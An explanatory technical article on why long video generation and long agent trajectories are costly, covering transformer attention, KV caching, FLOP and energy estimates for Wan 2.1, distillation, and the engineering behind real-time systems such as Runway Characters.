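# The cost of generating long videos and long agent trajectories, and what it means for world models, planning and monitoring

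## What does a model compute when it generates a long video or works through a long task?

Video generation models turn a text description, a still image or a user's controls into video. Language agents are programs in which a language model works on a task by calling tools, such as a command line or a web browser, until it finishes. Almost all leading systems of both kinds use the transformer, a neural network that breaks its input into small units called tokens and lets each token draw information from the others. A token is a word or part of a word in text, and a small patch of compressed picture in video. Transformers handle short inputs well but have difficulty with long ones, because at each step the model must take into account everything it has already produced. The computation this requires affects how long a generated video can run, whether a robot or software agent can simulate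 the outcomes of its actions before choosing one, and how much computing power one AI model needs to check hours of another's work.

### How a video model makes a five-second clip

Wan 2.1, an open family of video models from Alibaba, is a convenient example because several later, faster systems start from it. Its larger version has 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). By default it generates about five seconds of video, as 81 frames of 1280 by 720 pixels at 16 frames per second, according to the settings in *YoCausal* (2026), a comparison of 13 open video models.

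Those 81 frames hold about 224 million numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel, which is far too many to feed to a transformer directly. A separate network therefore compresses them first. According to the technical report *Wan* (2025), this network shrinks height and width eightfold and merges every four frames into one compressed, or latent, frame. The first frame is compressed on its own, so 81 frames become 1 + 80/4 = 21 latent frames. Each is a grid of 160 by 90 cells with 16 numbers per cell, so the whole clip takes up 4.8 million numbers.

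The transformer then groups the cells into two-by-two patches, and each patch is one token. A latent frame has 80 × 45 = 3,600 tokens, and the clip has 75,600.

To generate a new clip, the model starts from a latent clip of random noise, the same shape as a compressed video, and gradually turns it into video, which makes it a diffusion model. In training, the network receives blends of clean latent video x₁ and noise x₀ in varying proportions, x_t = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀, and learns to predict the difference x₁ − x₀, which is the direction from the noise towards the video. During generation, the model starts at t = 0 and follows its own predictions to t = 1 in small denoising steps. Wan typically takes about 50 steps, and each one sends all 75,600 tokens through the whole network. The decoder half of the compression network then turns the 21 latent frames into 81 frames of pixels.

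### Attention and the KV cache

Attention is the operation that makes long sequences take so much computation. For each token, it assigns a weight to every other token that the token has access to, and uses those weights to combine information from them. For example, a short text might consist of three tokens, "The", "dog" and "barked". The network computes three lists of numbers from each token, called a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what sort of information would be useful to the token, the key encodes what sort the token can provide, and the value is the information itself.

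Suppose "barked" has the query (2, 1), and the keys are (0, 0) for "The", (1, 0) for "dog" and (0, 1) for "barked". Multiplying the query with each key, entry by entry, and adding up gives scores of 0, 2 and 1. A standard function, the softmax, turns these into positive weights that sum to one: about 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The updated "barked" is the average of the three values under those weights, so two thirds of it comes from "dog", the word that tells the model who did the barking. (Real models use much longer lists, rescale the scores, and repeat all this in dozens of layers.)

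If all three tokens attended to one another, there would be nine scores. But a language model writes from left to right, so each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, which makes six. A fourth token, "loudly", can attend to the earlier three, but they cannot attend to it, so their keys and values stay the same. The model can keep these in memory, in the KV cache, and compute only one new query, one key, one value and four scores. The cache saves a lot of repeated work, but it gets longer with every token, and each new token still has to attend to all of it.

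### An agent at work

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex handles a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The program around the model first assembles a prompt: general instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on the agent's permissions, the current folder, and then the user's request. The model's first output is a command to print the README. The program runs the command, adds both the command and its result to the end of the prompt, and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user and no further tool call. If the user replies that the diagram is missing the bike shed, the program adds the reply to the end of the prompt and restarts the loop, with everything earlier still in the prompt.

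The transcript grows as the agent works, and each call to the model takes in all of it. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls for a single request and fill its context window, the maximum number of tokens (input and output together) that one call can handle. To avoid this, Codex replaces the transcript with a shorter substitute once it passes a set length.

The full record of an agent's messages, tool calls and observations on a task is its trajectory. (Papers on video diffusion use the same word for the path from noise to clean video, as *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) does. The two senses have nothing to do with each other.)

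Codex normally only adds to the end of the prompt, except when it replaces the transcript with a shorter substitute, so the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. Bolin's team deliberately designed it this way, and it lets the provider keep the KV cache from one call and reuse it in the next, which is called prompt caching. But changing the list of tools partway through a task, for example, alters the prompt near its beginning, and the model then has to process nearly the entire transcript again.

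### Whole clips and single frames

Wan cannot store past frames in this way, because no frame is finished until the whole clip is. *RhymeFlow* (2026), a paper on speeding up video diffusion, explains that the model updates all frames together, every frame attends to every other frame, and the content of every token changes at each denoising step. A key computed at step 10 is therefore out of date at step 11. Most of the best video models still use this whole-clip generation. *Focused Forcing* (2026) lists Wan, HunyuanVideo 1.5, LTX Video and Seedance 2 as examples, and credits attention across the whole clip with keeping the video consistent from start to finish.

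The alternative is frame-by-frame generation, in which the model produces video in order, one latent frame or short chunk at a time. The tokens in a chunk attend to each other and to earlier chunks, but never to later ones. *HeadCast* (2026) explains that this restriction makes earlier keys and values reusable, so a KV cache becomes useful again. *ReelCache* (2026) describes two nested loops, an outer one that generates successive chunks and an inner one that denoises each chunk. Many systems also discard the oldest cache entries as new ones arrive, so the model attends only to a window of recent history.

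In video generation, unlike text generation, the keys and values left over from the last denoising step are slightly wrong, because that step works on a chunk that is still slightly noisy. The usual fix is to run the network once more on the finished chunk, just to write clean entries into the cache. When Chou, Yang and colleagues (2026) left this pass out in *FastFrames*, quality dropped substantially.

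Interaction requires frame-by-frame generation. Suppose a user steering a camera down a generated street presses "left" at the third second. In a whole-clip model, the frames of the third second depend on those of the fourth and fifth, which depend on key presses the user has not made yet, so a faster model would not solve the problem. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make this point in *From Slow Bidirectional to Fast Autoregressive Video Diffusion Models*, where they convert a whole-clip model into a frame-by-frame one. The original took 219 seconds to produce 128 frames, and the user saw nothing until the end. The converted model showed its first frames after 1.3 seconds and then generated about 9.4 frames per second. Some of that gain came from cutting the number of denoising steps from 50 to 4 rather than from changing the order of generation.

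The frame-by-frame model can't revise what it has already generated. Each chunk builds on earlier ones that may contain mistakes, and those mistakes can compound. This gradual loss of quality is called drift.

### World models, rollouts and horizons

A video generator that accepts actions as it runs can serve as a world model, meaning a model that predicts how an environment will change, usually given an agent's actions. *Video Generation Models as World Models* (He, Guo et al., 2026) writes this as P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t), the probability of the next state given the current state and action. In a video model, the states are frames or latent frames. Many world models save computation by predicting only compressed states, without producing pixels.

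The model needs more than the latest frame, though the formula seems to suggest otherwise, because that frame does not show what is behind the camera. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025), which introduces a Google DeepMind world model that users can walk around in, gives the example of a user who returns to a place after a minute. The model has to find the relevant information from a minute ago, and it has to do such lookups several times a second as new inputs arrive, while the history it searches keeps getting longer.

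A rollout is a sequence of future states that a world model generates, each following from the last. An agent can plan by generating one rollout for each action it is considering and comparing the outcomes. The horizon is how far a rollout or task extends, measured in seconds, frames, steps or tokens. A model's memory can be shorter than its horizon, as with Genie 3, which ran for a few minutes but had a visual memory of about one minute. Its successor, Genie 4, was announced in October 2026 and adds sound and more advanced physics to real-time interaction (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026, *Genie 4*). Only selected testers have access (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*).

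### Four meanings of "cost"

Arithmetic is the number of operations a computation takes. When Wan's 75,600 tokens all attend to one another, the model computes about 5.7 billion attention scores in every layer at every denoising step.

Memory is how much data the hardware must hold at once. Wan's developers estimate that training their 14-billion-parameter model on a single million-token sequence produces more than 8 terabytes of intermediate results, far more than any single graphics processor (GPU) can hold. A model can often use more memory to do less arithmetic, or the reverse. The standard example is the KV cache, which uses memory to avoid repeating arithmetic.

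Delay is the time between an input and the response to it, and a model with a high frame rate can still have a long delay. Chou and colleagues point out that a model which produces 30 frames in a single one-second batch runs at 30 frames per second but keeps its user waiting for a full second. They aimed for a delay of 50 milliseconds because people begin to notice a lag at around 50 to 60. They timed several models on one Nvidia B200 GPU at the lower resolution of 832 by 480. The small version of Wan 2.1, which generates whole clips, took 30.4 seconds to respond. Causal Forcing++, the fastest earlier frame-by-frame model of the same size, took 272 milliseconds, and their own FastFrames took 36. Denoising took only about 83 of Causal Forcing++'s 272 milliseconds, while refreshing the cache took 42 and decoding the result into pixels took 147.

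Reducing delay can cost more money. When Chou and colleagues spread their small model over eight GPUs, the delay fell from 36 milliseconds to 14. But the eight GPUs together used 112 milliseconds of GPU time, about three times what the single GPU used, so each response costs more to produce. For language agents, the price can fall without the transcript getting shorter. Prompt caching cuts the charge for input tokens by up to 90 percent, according to a practitioner's blog post, *Prompt Caching in Codex CLI* (2026).

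### Why video is the harder case

Wan compresses video at 16 frames per second to four latent frames per second. Each latent frame is 3,600 tokens at 720p, so one second of video is 14,400 tokens and one minute is about 864,000. A 100,000-word novel is about 133,000 tokens, assuming the usual rate of about four tokens to three English words. That equals a little over nine seconds of 720p video. An agent that added 2,000 tokens to its transcript with every tool call would need more than 400 calls to match one minute of video.

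Each of those video tokens also takes more computation to generate. A language model runs each token through the network once, whereas even the two-step Causal Forcing++ runs each video token through three times, twice to denoise it and once to refresh the cache. Interactive video also has to meet a deadline several times a second, while an agent can wait for its tests to run.

The fast systems meet the deadline partly by keeping little video in their cache. At the resolution Chou and colleagues used, a latent frame is 1,560 tokens, and the full cache in their tests holds 32,760 tokens, which is 21 latent frames or about five seconds of video. The model does respond in 36 milliseconds, but if a user turned the camera back after half a minute, the earlier view would no longer be in the cache.

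Much of a long video's history may be dispensable because neighbouring frames are nearly alike. According to He and colleagues, an efficient model should remove this redundancy as long as it preserves the content. Codex can replace a long transcript with a summary because the agent mostly needs the gist. But it is harder to know which parts of a generated street a model can safely discard, because that depends on where the user will look next.

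## How does the cost grow as the video gets longer?

In a whole-clip model every token attends to every other, so doubling the number of frames roughly quadruples the number of token pairs to compare. The total computation rises steeply only if attention is a large part of it. In *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025) worked out how much of the computation is attention in the small, 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1. They counted the model's arithmetic operations, used the count to predict its running time, and checked the prediction by timing the model on a GPU.

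### Counting the operations

For a video H pixels high and W pixels wide, with T frames after the first one, the number of tokens is

L = (1 + T/4) × (H/16) × (W/16)

The 4 and the 16s in the formula come from Wan's compression and its two-by-two patches. The formula gives 75,600 tokens for the default five-second clip at 720p.

In each transformer layer, these tokens attend to one another (self-attention) and to the text prompt (cross-attention), and then each token passes separately through a small feed-forward network. The amount of computation depends on L and on the model's width d, which is how many numbers the network holds for each token. Delavande and colleagues measure it in floating-point operations (FLOPs), counting one multiplication plus one addition as two.

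Self-attention first multiplies each token by three d-by-d matrices to get its query, key and value. Each multiplication takes 2d² FLOPs, so the three take 6Ld² for L tokens. The model then compares every query with every key, which takes 2d FLOPs for each of the L² pairs, or 2L²d. Averaging the values under the resulting weights takes another 2L²d, and a final matrix multiplication adds 2Ld². The total is 8Ld² + 4L²d FLOPs.

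Cross-attention costs about 4Ld². It has no L² term because the text always has 512 tokens, however long the video is. (Comparing the video with those 512 tokens adds roughly one more Ld², which the times below include.) The feed-forward part widens each token from d numbers to 4d and shrinks it back, at a cost of 16Ld². For one layer, then:

cost ≈ 28Ld² + 4L²d

The two terms are equal when L = 7d. Delavande and colleagues take d to be 2,048, so the terms are equal at about 14,300 tokens. At 720p, that is four latent frames, or 13 frames of real video, which last 0.8 seconds at 16 frames per second. In any longer clip, comparing tokens with one another takes more arithmetic than everything else the transformer does. In a five-second clip, these comparisons account for 84 percent of the arithmetic.

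*Wan* uses the same formula, including the coefficient of 4 on the quadratic term. It also reports that attention can take up to 95 percent of training time once a sequence reaches a million tokens.

### From operations to seconds

Delavande and colleagues calculate the compute for a whole clip by multiplying the FLOPs for one layer by 32 layers, 50 denoising steps and 2 passes per step. The second pass comes from classifier-free guidance, a common technique that runs the model once with the prompt and once without it, then exaggerates the difference so that the video follows the prompt more closely. A five-second clip therefore takes 100 passes, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs in total.

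Nvidia rates the H100, the GPU in these tests, at 989 trillion FLOPs per second. The clip would take 181 seconds at that speed, but no real program keeps a GPU at its rated peak. Delavande and colleagues estimate that Wan sustains 45.6 percent of the peak, which would make the clip take 397 seconds, and the measured time was 410 seconds. The GPU draws close to its maximum of 700 watts throughout, so its energy use is almost proportional to time. Drawing 700 watts for 410 seconds would use about 80 watt-hours (Wh), and the GPU's measured use was 78.8 Wh.

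The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the 45.6 percent came from fitting the formula to the measured times. Fitting one number can put the predictions at the right general level, but it can't make them rise at the right rate as the video gets longer or sharper, so the experiments were really a test of that rate.

For these experiments they used one H100 with 80 GB of memory, ran no other jobs on the machine, and kept the default settings of the public code on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Each measurement consisted of two warm-up runs and five recorded ones. They used a single prompt throughout, because the model pads every prompt to 512 tokens and its wording doesn't affect the running time. Then they varied one setting at a time:

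| What they varied | Range | Held fixed | Average error, time | Average error, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 256 × 256 to 3520 × 1980 | 81 frames, 50 steps | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| Number of frames | 4 to 100 | 720p, 50 steps | 10.5% | 6.6% |
| Denoising steps | 1 to 200 | 720p, 81 frames | 1.9% | 1.9% |

Time and energy grew linearly with the number of steps and quadratically with resolution and frames, as the formula predicts. An error of 10 to 14 percent is small when the quantity being predicted varies by a factor of hundreds.

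### The constants are wrong, and it hardly matters

The study lists the small model as 2,048 numbers wide, with 32 layers and a feed-forward part that widens each token to 8,192 numbers. The model card that the developers published with the weights (Wan, 2025) instead lists a width of 1,536, 30 layers and a feed-forward width of 8,960.

With the published constants, the five-second clip takes about 1.25 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, 30 percent fewer than Delavande and colleagues counted. The measured time is still 410 seconds, so the GPU must have been running at about 31 percent of its peak. The fitted efficiency of 45.6 percent was too high because it compensated for the overcounted FLOPs. The correction barely moves the crossover, to about 13,600 tokens, and changes the predicted times for longer videos by only a few percent. The formula is therefore a sound guide to running time, but 45.6 percent is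 not a reliable figure for the H100's efficiency.

Delavande and colleagues found that the larger Wan model took 4.6 times as long as the small one to make the same clip, although it has about eleven times as many parameters. The formula predicts a ratio of 5.2 from the widths and depths on the model card. The parameter count grows with the square of the width, but the quadratic term grows in proportion to the width, so on long sequences a big model takes less extra time than its size suggests.

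*GRACE* (2026), a separate paper on compressing video into fewer tokens, reports timings for the 14-billion-parameter Wan. The model took 851.5 seconds with about 32,800 tokens, the size of a five-second clip at 832 by 480, and 75.8 seconds when the same video was compressed to 4,300 tokens. That is an elevenfold speedup from 7.6 times fewer tokens. If time grew purely with the square of the length, the speedup would have been 58-fold. The full formula gives 14-fold, because the crossover in a model this wide comes at about 29,000 tokens, so the linear terms still account for nearly half the computation at 32,800. Decoding and other fixed overhead could explain the remaining gap.

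### Seven models side by side

Delavande and colleagues also ran seven open models at their default settings, with 50 prompts each. The energy figures below include the GPU, CPU and memory, and the GPU always accounted for more than 80 percent of the total.

| Model | Steps | Frames | Resolution | Time (s) | Energy (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1, 14B | 50 | 81 | 1280 × 720 | 1,875 | 415 |
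| Wan 2.1, 1.3B | 50 | 81 | 1280 × 720 | 410 | 90.5 |
| Mochi 1 | 64 | 84 | 848 × 480 | 263 | 52.1 |
| CogVideoX, 5B | 50 | 49 | 720 × 480 | 124 | 25.3 |
| CogVideoX, 2B | 50 | 49 | 720 × 480 | 50.6 | 9.7 |
| LTX-Video 0.9.7 | 40 | 121 | 704 × 512 | 9.7 | 3.7 |
| AnimateDiff | 4 | 16 | 512 × 512 | 0.68 | 0.14 |

The most energy-intensive clip used nearly 3,000 times as much energy as the least, but Wan made 81 frames at 720p in 50 steps, while AnimateDiff made 16 small frames in four. LTX-Video's clip had more frames than Wan's, yet used less than a hundredth of the energy of the larger Wan model's clip. Part of the reason is that LTX-Video compresses video much more. In *GRACE*'s comparison, it works with 4,300 tokens and Wan with 32,800.

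*Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured a different set of video models on H100 and newer B200 GPUs and found a similar spread, from 26 to 1,160 kilojoules per video (about 7 to 320 Wh). It concluded that resolution, frame count and number of steps affect energy use at least as much as model size. CogVideoX 1.5, with 5 billion parameters, used more energy than the 14-billion-parameter Wan because it generated larger frames.

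Chung and colleagues ran the larger Wan at 832 by 480, and their figures imply about 80 Wh of GPU energy per clip. Delavande and colleagues measured 360 Wh on the GPU at 720p, which the formula scales down to about 92 Wh at the lower resolution. The comparison is rough because the chips and software differed, but the two figures are close.

The study's main limitation is that it timed the public code without the shortcuts a commercial service would use. One of these, diffusion caching, reuses results from one denoising step in the next. Another, quantization, stores numbers with fewer bits. Wan's developers report speedups of 1.62 times from caching and 1.27 times from 8-bit attention, which together would roughly halve the times here. Delavande and colleagues also didn't measure video quality, so their table doesn't show whether the clips that took less time to generate were any good. They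 tested only one type of GPU, and none of the models they ran generated sound, though some commercial models do.

It is unclear how closely the formula matches commercial services, because companies rarely publish their energy use. In *Measured from the feed*, Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026) refitted the formula and got 366 Wh for an eight-second 720p clip at 24 frames per second. For the same clip, Jegham and colleagues estimated 102 Wh for Seedance 1.5, 31 Wh for Veo 3 and 383 Wh for the larger Wan. They inferred these figures from model designs and visible settings, and did not measure them directly. If these estimates are roughly right, Seedance and Veo use about 4 to 12 times less energy than the formula predicts. Coignion and colleagues therefore describe the formula as a model of "an unoptimized research configuration" and scale it down with a single factor. This lowers every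 estimate by the same proportion, so the relative growth in energy use with video length stays the same.

### One minute as a single clip

A 60-second video at 16 frames per second has 961 frames, counting the first, which compress to 241 latent frames, or 867,600 tokens at 720p. With Delavande's constants and efficiency, generating it as one clip would take about 44,500 seconds (12.4 hours) on one H100. That is 112 times as long as the five-second clip takes, for a video 12 times as long. The GPU alone would use nearly 9 kilowatt-hours.

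Doubling a clip's length multiplies the generation time by a larger factor when the clip is already long. Going from five seconds to ten multiplies the time by 3.5, because the terms that grow linearly with length still account for a sixth of the compute at five seconds. At one minute the quadratic term accounts for 98 percent of the total, so doubling the length again would take almost four times as long.

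The 12-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest video Delavande and colleagues generated had 100 frames, about six seconds. But the compute attention needs depends on the number of tokens, whether they come from more frames or larger ones. Their largest test, 81 frames at 3520 by 1980, had roughly 570,000 tokens, about two thirds as many as the minute of 720p, so the formula isn't applied far beyond the range they tested. The video itself might not be worth watching, because Wan was trained on five-second clips.

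More GPUs would shorten the wait. In *ScaleFusion*, Yang, Wu and colleagues built a system that spreads the generation of long, high-resolution video (up to 20 seconds at 1080p) over several machines. Going from 8 GPUs to 32 made it 3.6 times as fast but used about 11 percent more GPU time per video.

### The same minute, frame by frame

A model that generates one latent frame at a time, keeping all earlier frames in its KV cache, compares each frame only with itself and the frames before it. The first latent frame attends to one frame, the second to two, and the 241st to all 241. A video of F latent frames therefore requires F(F + 1)/2 frame pairs, compared with F² when the whole clip is generated at once. This roughly halves the quadratic term, to 2L²d per layer, but computation still grows quadratically with the length of the video.

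If the model instead attends only to a window of recent frames, each new latent frame takes the same amount of compute, however long the video already is. The quadratic term 4L²d becomes 4LMd, where M is the number of tokens in the window, so total compute grows linearly with video length. Delavande and colleagues mention this substitution in an appendix but didn't test it.

The table below shows the one-minute video with a window of 21 latent frames, the length of Wan's whole five-second clip. The times again use Delavande's constants. The last column assumes four passes per latent frame, typical of fast frame-by-frame systems, instead of 100.

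| How the model generates the minute | Quadratic or window term, per layer and pass | Time at 100 passes | Time at 4 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole clip | 4L²d | 12.4 hours | 30 minutes |
| Frame by frame, full history | about 2L²d | 6.3 hours | 15 minutes |
| Frame by frame, 21-frame window | 4LMd | 73 minutes | 3 minutes |

Two changes account for most of the drop from 12 hours to 3 minutes. Cutting the passes from 100 to 4 divides every time in the table by 25, whatever the video's length. The window divides the time by about 10 for this video, and by more for longer ones. For two minutes of video at four passes, the windowed model takes 6 minutes, while the model with full history takes 59.

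Even at 3 minutes, generation is three times slower than real time, because each latent frame represents a quarter of a second of video and takes about three quarters of a second to generate. At 832 by 480, where a latent frame has 1,560 tokens instead of 3,600, the same calculation gives about 0.17 seconds per latent frame. That is fast enough for a user to watch the video as the model generates it, which helps explain why so many interactive systems use that resolution.

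These estimates assume that the GPU works as efficiently frame by frame as it does on whole clips, which is plausible. An H100 slows down waiting for data from memory when a program does fewer than about 295 FLOPs per byte it reads. With 3,600 new tokens attending to the cache at once, the model does about 3,600 FLOPs per cached byte, well above that threshold.

### Storing the history

A model that keeps its full history in context also has to store it in memory. For every token, each layer stores a key and a value, both d numbers long, and each number takes 2 bytes in the usual 16-bit format. With 32 layers and d = 2,048, that comes to 2 × 2,048 × 2 × 32 = 262,144 bytes per token. The 867,600 tokens of the one-minute video would need about 227 GB, but the H100 has 80 GB of memory. With the constants from the model card, they would need 160 GB, still twice the H100's memory.

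The cache grows in proportion to the video's length, more slowly than the arithmetic, but it becomes a problem sooner. With Delavande's constants, the cache would fill an H100's memory after about 21 seconds of video, even if the model's weights took up no room. At four passes per latent frame, the GPU would take two minutes to generate that much video. With the card's constants, the memory would fill after about 30 seconds of video.

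A 21-frame window needs at most 20 GB of memory with Delavande's constants, and 14 GB with the card's, however long the video runs. For the 14-billion-parameter Wan, keeping a full minute of history would take about 710 GB, and the history would fill an H100 with nothing else in memory in less than seven seconds of video.

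## What does generated video cost in practice, and what has brought it down?

The small Wan model that Delavande and colleagues tested took 410 seconds on an H100 to make five seconds of video. At that rate, an hour of video would take about 81 GPU-hours. H100 rental prices vary by seller and contract length, but at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that hour of video would cost about $243.

Runway, a company that sells video generation tools, streams video from a far larger model for about $12 an hour at the same rental price. Its product Runway Characters animates a face that listens to the user and talks back. The paper *Runway Characters* (Agarwal, Andeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with about 57 billion parameters, 44 times as many as the small Wan, that produces 24 frames per second at 704 by 1088 pixels on four H100s. Each frame takes about 93 trillion operations, while the small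 Wan takes about 1,540 trillion, calculated from the constants on its model card, for a frame a fifth larger.

Most of that gap exists because Runway's model sends each latent frame through the network four times instead of 100, and uses only 757 tokens per latent frame, while Wan uses 3,600 at 720p.

### Why diffusion takes so many passes

A diffusion model can't turn noise into video in a single step, because its first prediction is an average over all the videos the noise could become. Suppose a "video" were a single number, and real videos were −1 or +1 equally often. If generation starts from a noise value of 0.5, that value contains no information about which video to make, so the network's best prediction is the average of the two, 0. A single step would produce that 0, which matches no real video, just as a single step in a real model would produce a blur.

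With two steps, the model moves halfway, to 0.25, and then guesses again. A half-noisy value of 0.25 is somewhat more likely to have come from +1 than from −1, so the new guess is 0.46, which is the final output. With four steps, the successive guesses are 0, 0.17, 0.54 and 1.00, so the model reaches a real video. An actual clip has millions of numbers that have to agree with one another, and Wan takes about 50 steps to generate one. Classifier-free guidance requires two passes per step, which brings the total to about 100 passes.

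### Distillation

Distillation trains a second network, the student, to produce in a few steps what the original network, the teacher, produces in many. NVIDIA's *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) details the recipe for three simulators (of robot arms, traffic, and scenes that follow a physics simulator), all adapted from Cosmos 3, the company's whole-clip video model. The recipe applies two kinds of distillation, one after the other.

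The first is consistency distillation. At any point on the way from noise to video, the network's predicted direction v implies a guess at the finished clip:

f(x_t, t) = x_t + (1 − t) · v(x_t, t)

The teacher's guesses change along the path, as 0, 0.17, 0.54 and 1.00 did above. Training pushes the student to make the same guess at every point. It takes a partly noisy video, uses the frozen teacher to move it one small step towards the clean end, and penalises the student for any difference between its guesses from the two positions. At t = 1 the guess is the finished video itself, so matching the guesses pair by pair carries the correct answer back from the clean end to pure noise. A perfect student would guess +1 directly from 0.5.

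The teacher's small steps already include guidance, so the student learns the guided result and doesn't need the second pass. This accounts for a factor of two in the saving, and taking four steps instead of 50 accounts for the other factor of 12.5.

The second kind, distribution matching, judges the student's finished videos. The student generates a clip, the training program adds noise to it, and two other networks each estimate the clean clip underneath. One is the frozen teacher, which learned from real video. The other keeps training on the student's own output. Where their estimates differ, the student is making something more often or less often than the teacher would, and the difference gives the direction in which to correct it. The quantity that this reduces is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured at various noise levels:

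D = average over the student's videos of [log p_student − log p_teacher]

The average is over the videos that the student makes, so a student that has stopped making some kinds of video incurs little penalty. A distilled model can therefore lose variety without producing a visibly bad clip, and tests that score clips one at a time would miss this.

Going from 100 passes to 4 cuts the denoising arithmetic by a factor of 25, but it saves less time than that because the other work stays the same. Agarwal and colleagues ran StreamDiffusionV2, an open 14-billion-parameter system, on four H100s at 512 by 512. It made 30.2 frames per second with four denoising steps and 57.2 with one, so a quarter of the steps made it only 1.9 times as fast. Causal Forcing++, the frame-by-frame model that Chou and colleagues timed at 272 milliseconds, would be only 1.4 times as fast with no denoising at all, because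 decoding and refreshing its cache take up much of that time.

### Making the frames in order

Distillation alone leaves a model that still generates the whole clip at once. CausVid, from Yin and colleagues, makes the model generate frames in order and also reduces the number of denoising steps. Together, these changes shortened the wait for the first frame about 170-fold, but the total time for 128 frames only about 16-fold.

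NVIDIA does the conversion in stages. The whole-clip model first learns the new domain and its controls. It is then trained to produce each chunk from the real chunks before it (teacher forcing), with attention to later chunks blocked. Consistency distillation follows, and it also uses the real earlier chunks.

A model trained only this way has never been trained on its own mistakes, which makes drift worse. *Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by having the student generate entire clips from its own KV cache during training, then applying distribution matching to each whole clip. The student is therefore penalized for an early error that spoils a later frame. The *Self Forcing* version of the small Wan runs at about 17 frames per second on one H100 at 832 by 480, slightly faster than the video plays. NVIDIA's last stage follows the same method. To limit training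 memory, it backpropagates only through the final denoising pass of each chunk.

Choosing a chunk size means balancing video quality against response time. According to NVIDIA, larger chunks may look better because the frames within a chunk can adjust to one another, but the model needs all the controls for a chunk before it can start generating it. The traffic simulator generates video in 0.4-second chunks, so a steering command that arrives just after a chunk has begun has no effect until the next one.

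Runway keeps a separate KV cache for each of the four denoising passes, so each pass reads a history that the same pass wrote earlier. This avoids the usual extra pass for refreshing the cache but takes four times the cache memory, which is feasible because Runway's window is so short.

### Reusing results and storing smaller numbers

In a 50-step process, the network's input at step 21 is almost the same as at step 20, and so is its output. Diffusion caching, which is unrelated to the KV cache, therefore reuses an earlier output at some steps instead of running the network again. TeaCache, which Liu and colleagues published in 2024, uses little compute to estimate how much the output has changed since the last full pass, and runs the network again only when the estimate crosses a threshold. They reported speedups of up to 4.41 times on the open model Open-Sora-Plan, with almost no loss on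 a standard quality benchmark.

The saving from caching mostly disappears after distillation. When a model runs in only four steps, each step changes the video a great deal, so there is little computation to reuse. Multiplying TeaCache's factor of 4.41 by distillation's factor of 25 would count the same redundancy twice.

Lower precision adds to the speedup from distillation because it makes each remaining pass faster. The H100 can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, but real speedups are smaller. Wan's developers, for example, measured a 1.27-times speedup with 8-bit attention. Martian Lawyers Club's blog post *video generation on a laptop* (2026) reports a 2.14-times speedup for a whole pipeline with 4-bit integers. It describes the change in output as negligible but doesn't explain how the developers measured that change.

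Agarwal and colleagues are more cautious about 4-bit precision. With Nvidia's 4-bit format, two newer B200 chips could keep up with their real-time stream, but the pictures differed from the reference by about 3 decibels more than two ordinary runs of the same program differ from each other. They therefore treat the result as a limit on speed and don't use it. Keeping the cache in 8 bits saved 17 milliseconds per latent frame on H100s but added 2.4 to 6.7 milliseconds on B200s, where their software had no attention routine that could read the 8-bit format directly.

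### How Runway went from eight GPUs to four

Runway Characters launched on eight H100s per user, moved to four B200s, and now runs on four H100s. At 24 frames per second, a latent frame has to be ready every 166.7 milliseconds. The launch software took 240.9 milliseconds on four H100s for denoising alone.

Attention itself took only 13.7 of those milliseconds, while maintaining the KV cache took about 70. Models encode a token's position in the video by rotating its key through an angle that depends on that position. Runway's original code stored the keys unrotated and rotated the entire cache again in every attention call, of which there are 240 per latent frame (60 layers times four passes). It also converted the whole cache to 8-bit numbers each time, and shifted the window by copying it to make room for new frames.

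The new code rotates and converts each token once, when it enters the cache, and writes over the oldest frame in place. Cache upkeep fell to about 6 milliseconds and denoising to 159.3 milliseconds, 1.51 times as fast as before. Positions reset every seven seconds, and a step with a reset takes 263 milliseconds, but the player's small buffer of finished video usually hides the delay.

This change sacrificed the least of all those that made the system cheaper. Agarwal and colleagues compared the old and new software on 51 clips and found no loss in lip synchronisation beyond the normal variation between runs, although the automatic scorer works less well on cartoon and fantasy characters.

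Attention takes little compute in this system because the cache holds only 5,788 tokens, made up of 1,246 written once at the start of the session and six latent frames, or one second of video. Each latent frame takes about 345 trillion operations for the weights (57 billion weights × 757 tokens × four passes × two operations) and only about 30 trillion more for attention. Attention is therefore about 8 percent of the arithmetic, compared with 84 percent in the five-second Wan clip. One second of history is apparently enough for a face that stays in front of the camera, but it would be far too little for someone walking through a town.

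The stream needs 2.24 quadrillion operations per second, more than an H100's 8-bit peak of 1.98 quadrillion, so no software improvement would fit this model onto one H100. Runway splits every weight matrix across three GPUs, which compute partial results and add them together after each layer, 240 times per latent frame. A fourth GPU encodes the audio and decodes finished latent frames into pixels. Decoding takes 114 milliseconds and overlaps with the denoising of the next frame. Running the two one after the other would miss the deadline, according to Runway's engineering post *Building Runway Characters* (2026).

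The alternative is to arrange the GPUs like an assembly line, with each one handling some of the layers or one of the denoising steps. This produces many frames per second, but each frame is delayed because it has to pass through every GPU. StreamDiffusionV2 works this way. Agarwal and colleagues estimate its delay with four denoising steps at 2.2 seconds for small frames and 3.2 seconds for larger ones. Their own system takes about 0.3 seconds by the same measure.

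When Agarwal and colleagues spread the model over eight H100s, the time per latent frame fell from 161 to 129 milliseconds, a 1.25-fold speedup, but the total GPU time per latent frame rose by 60 percent. The single GPU that does the decoding had become the bottleneck.

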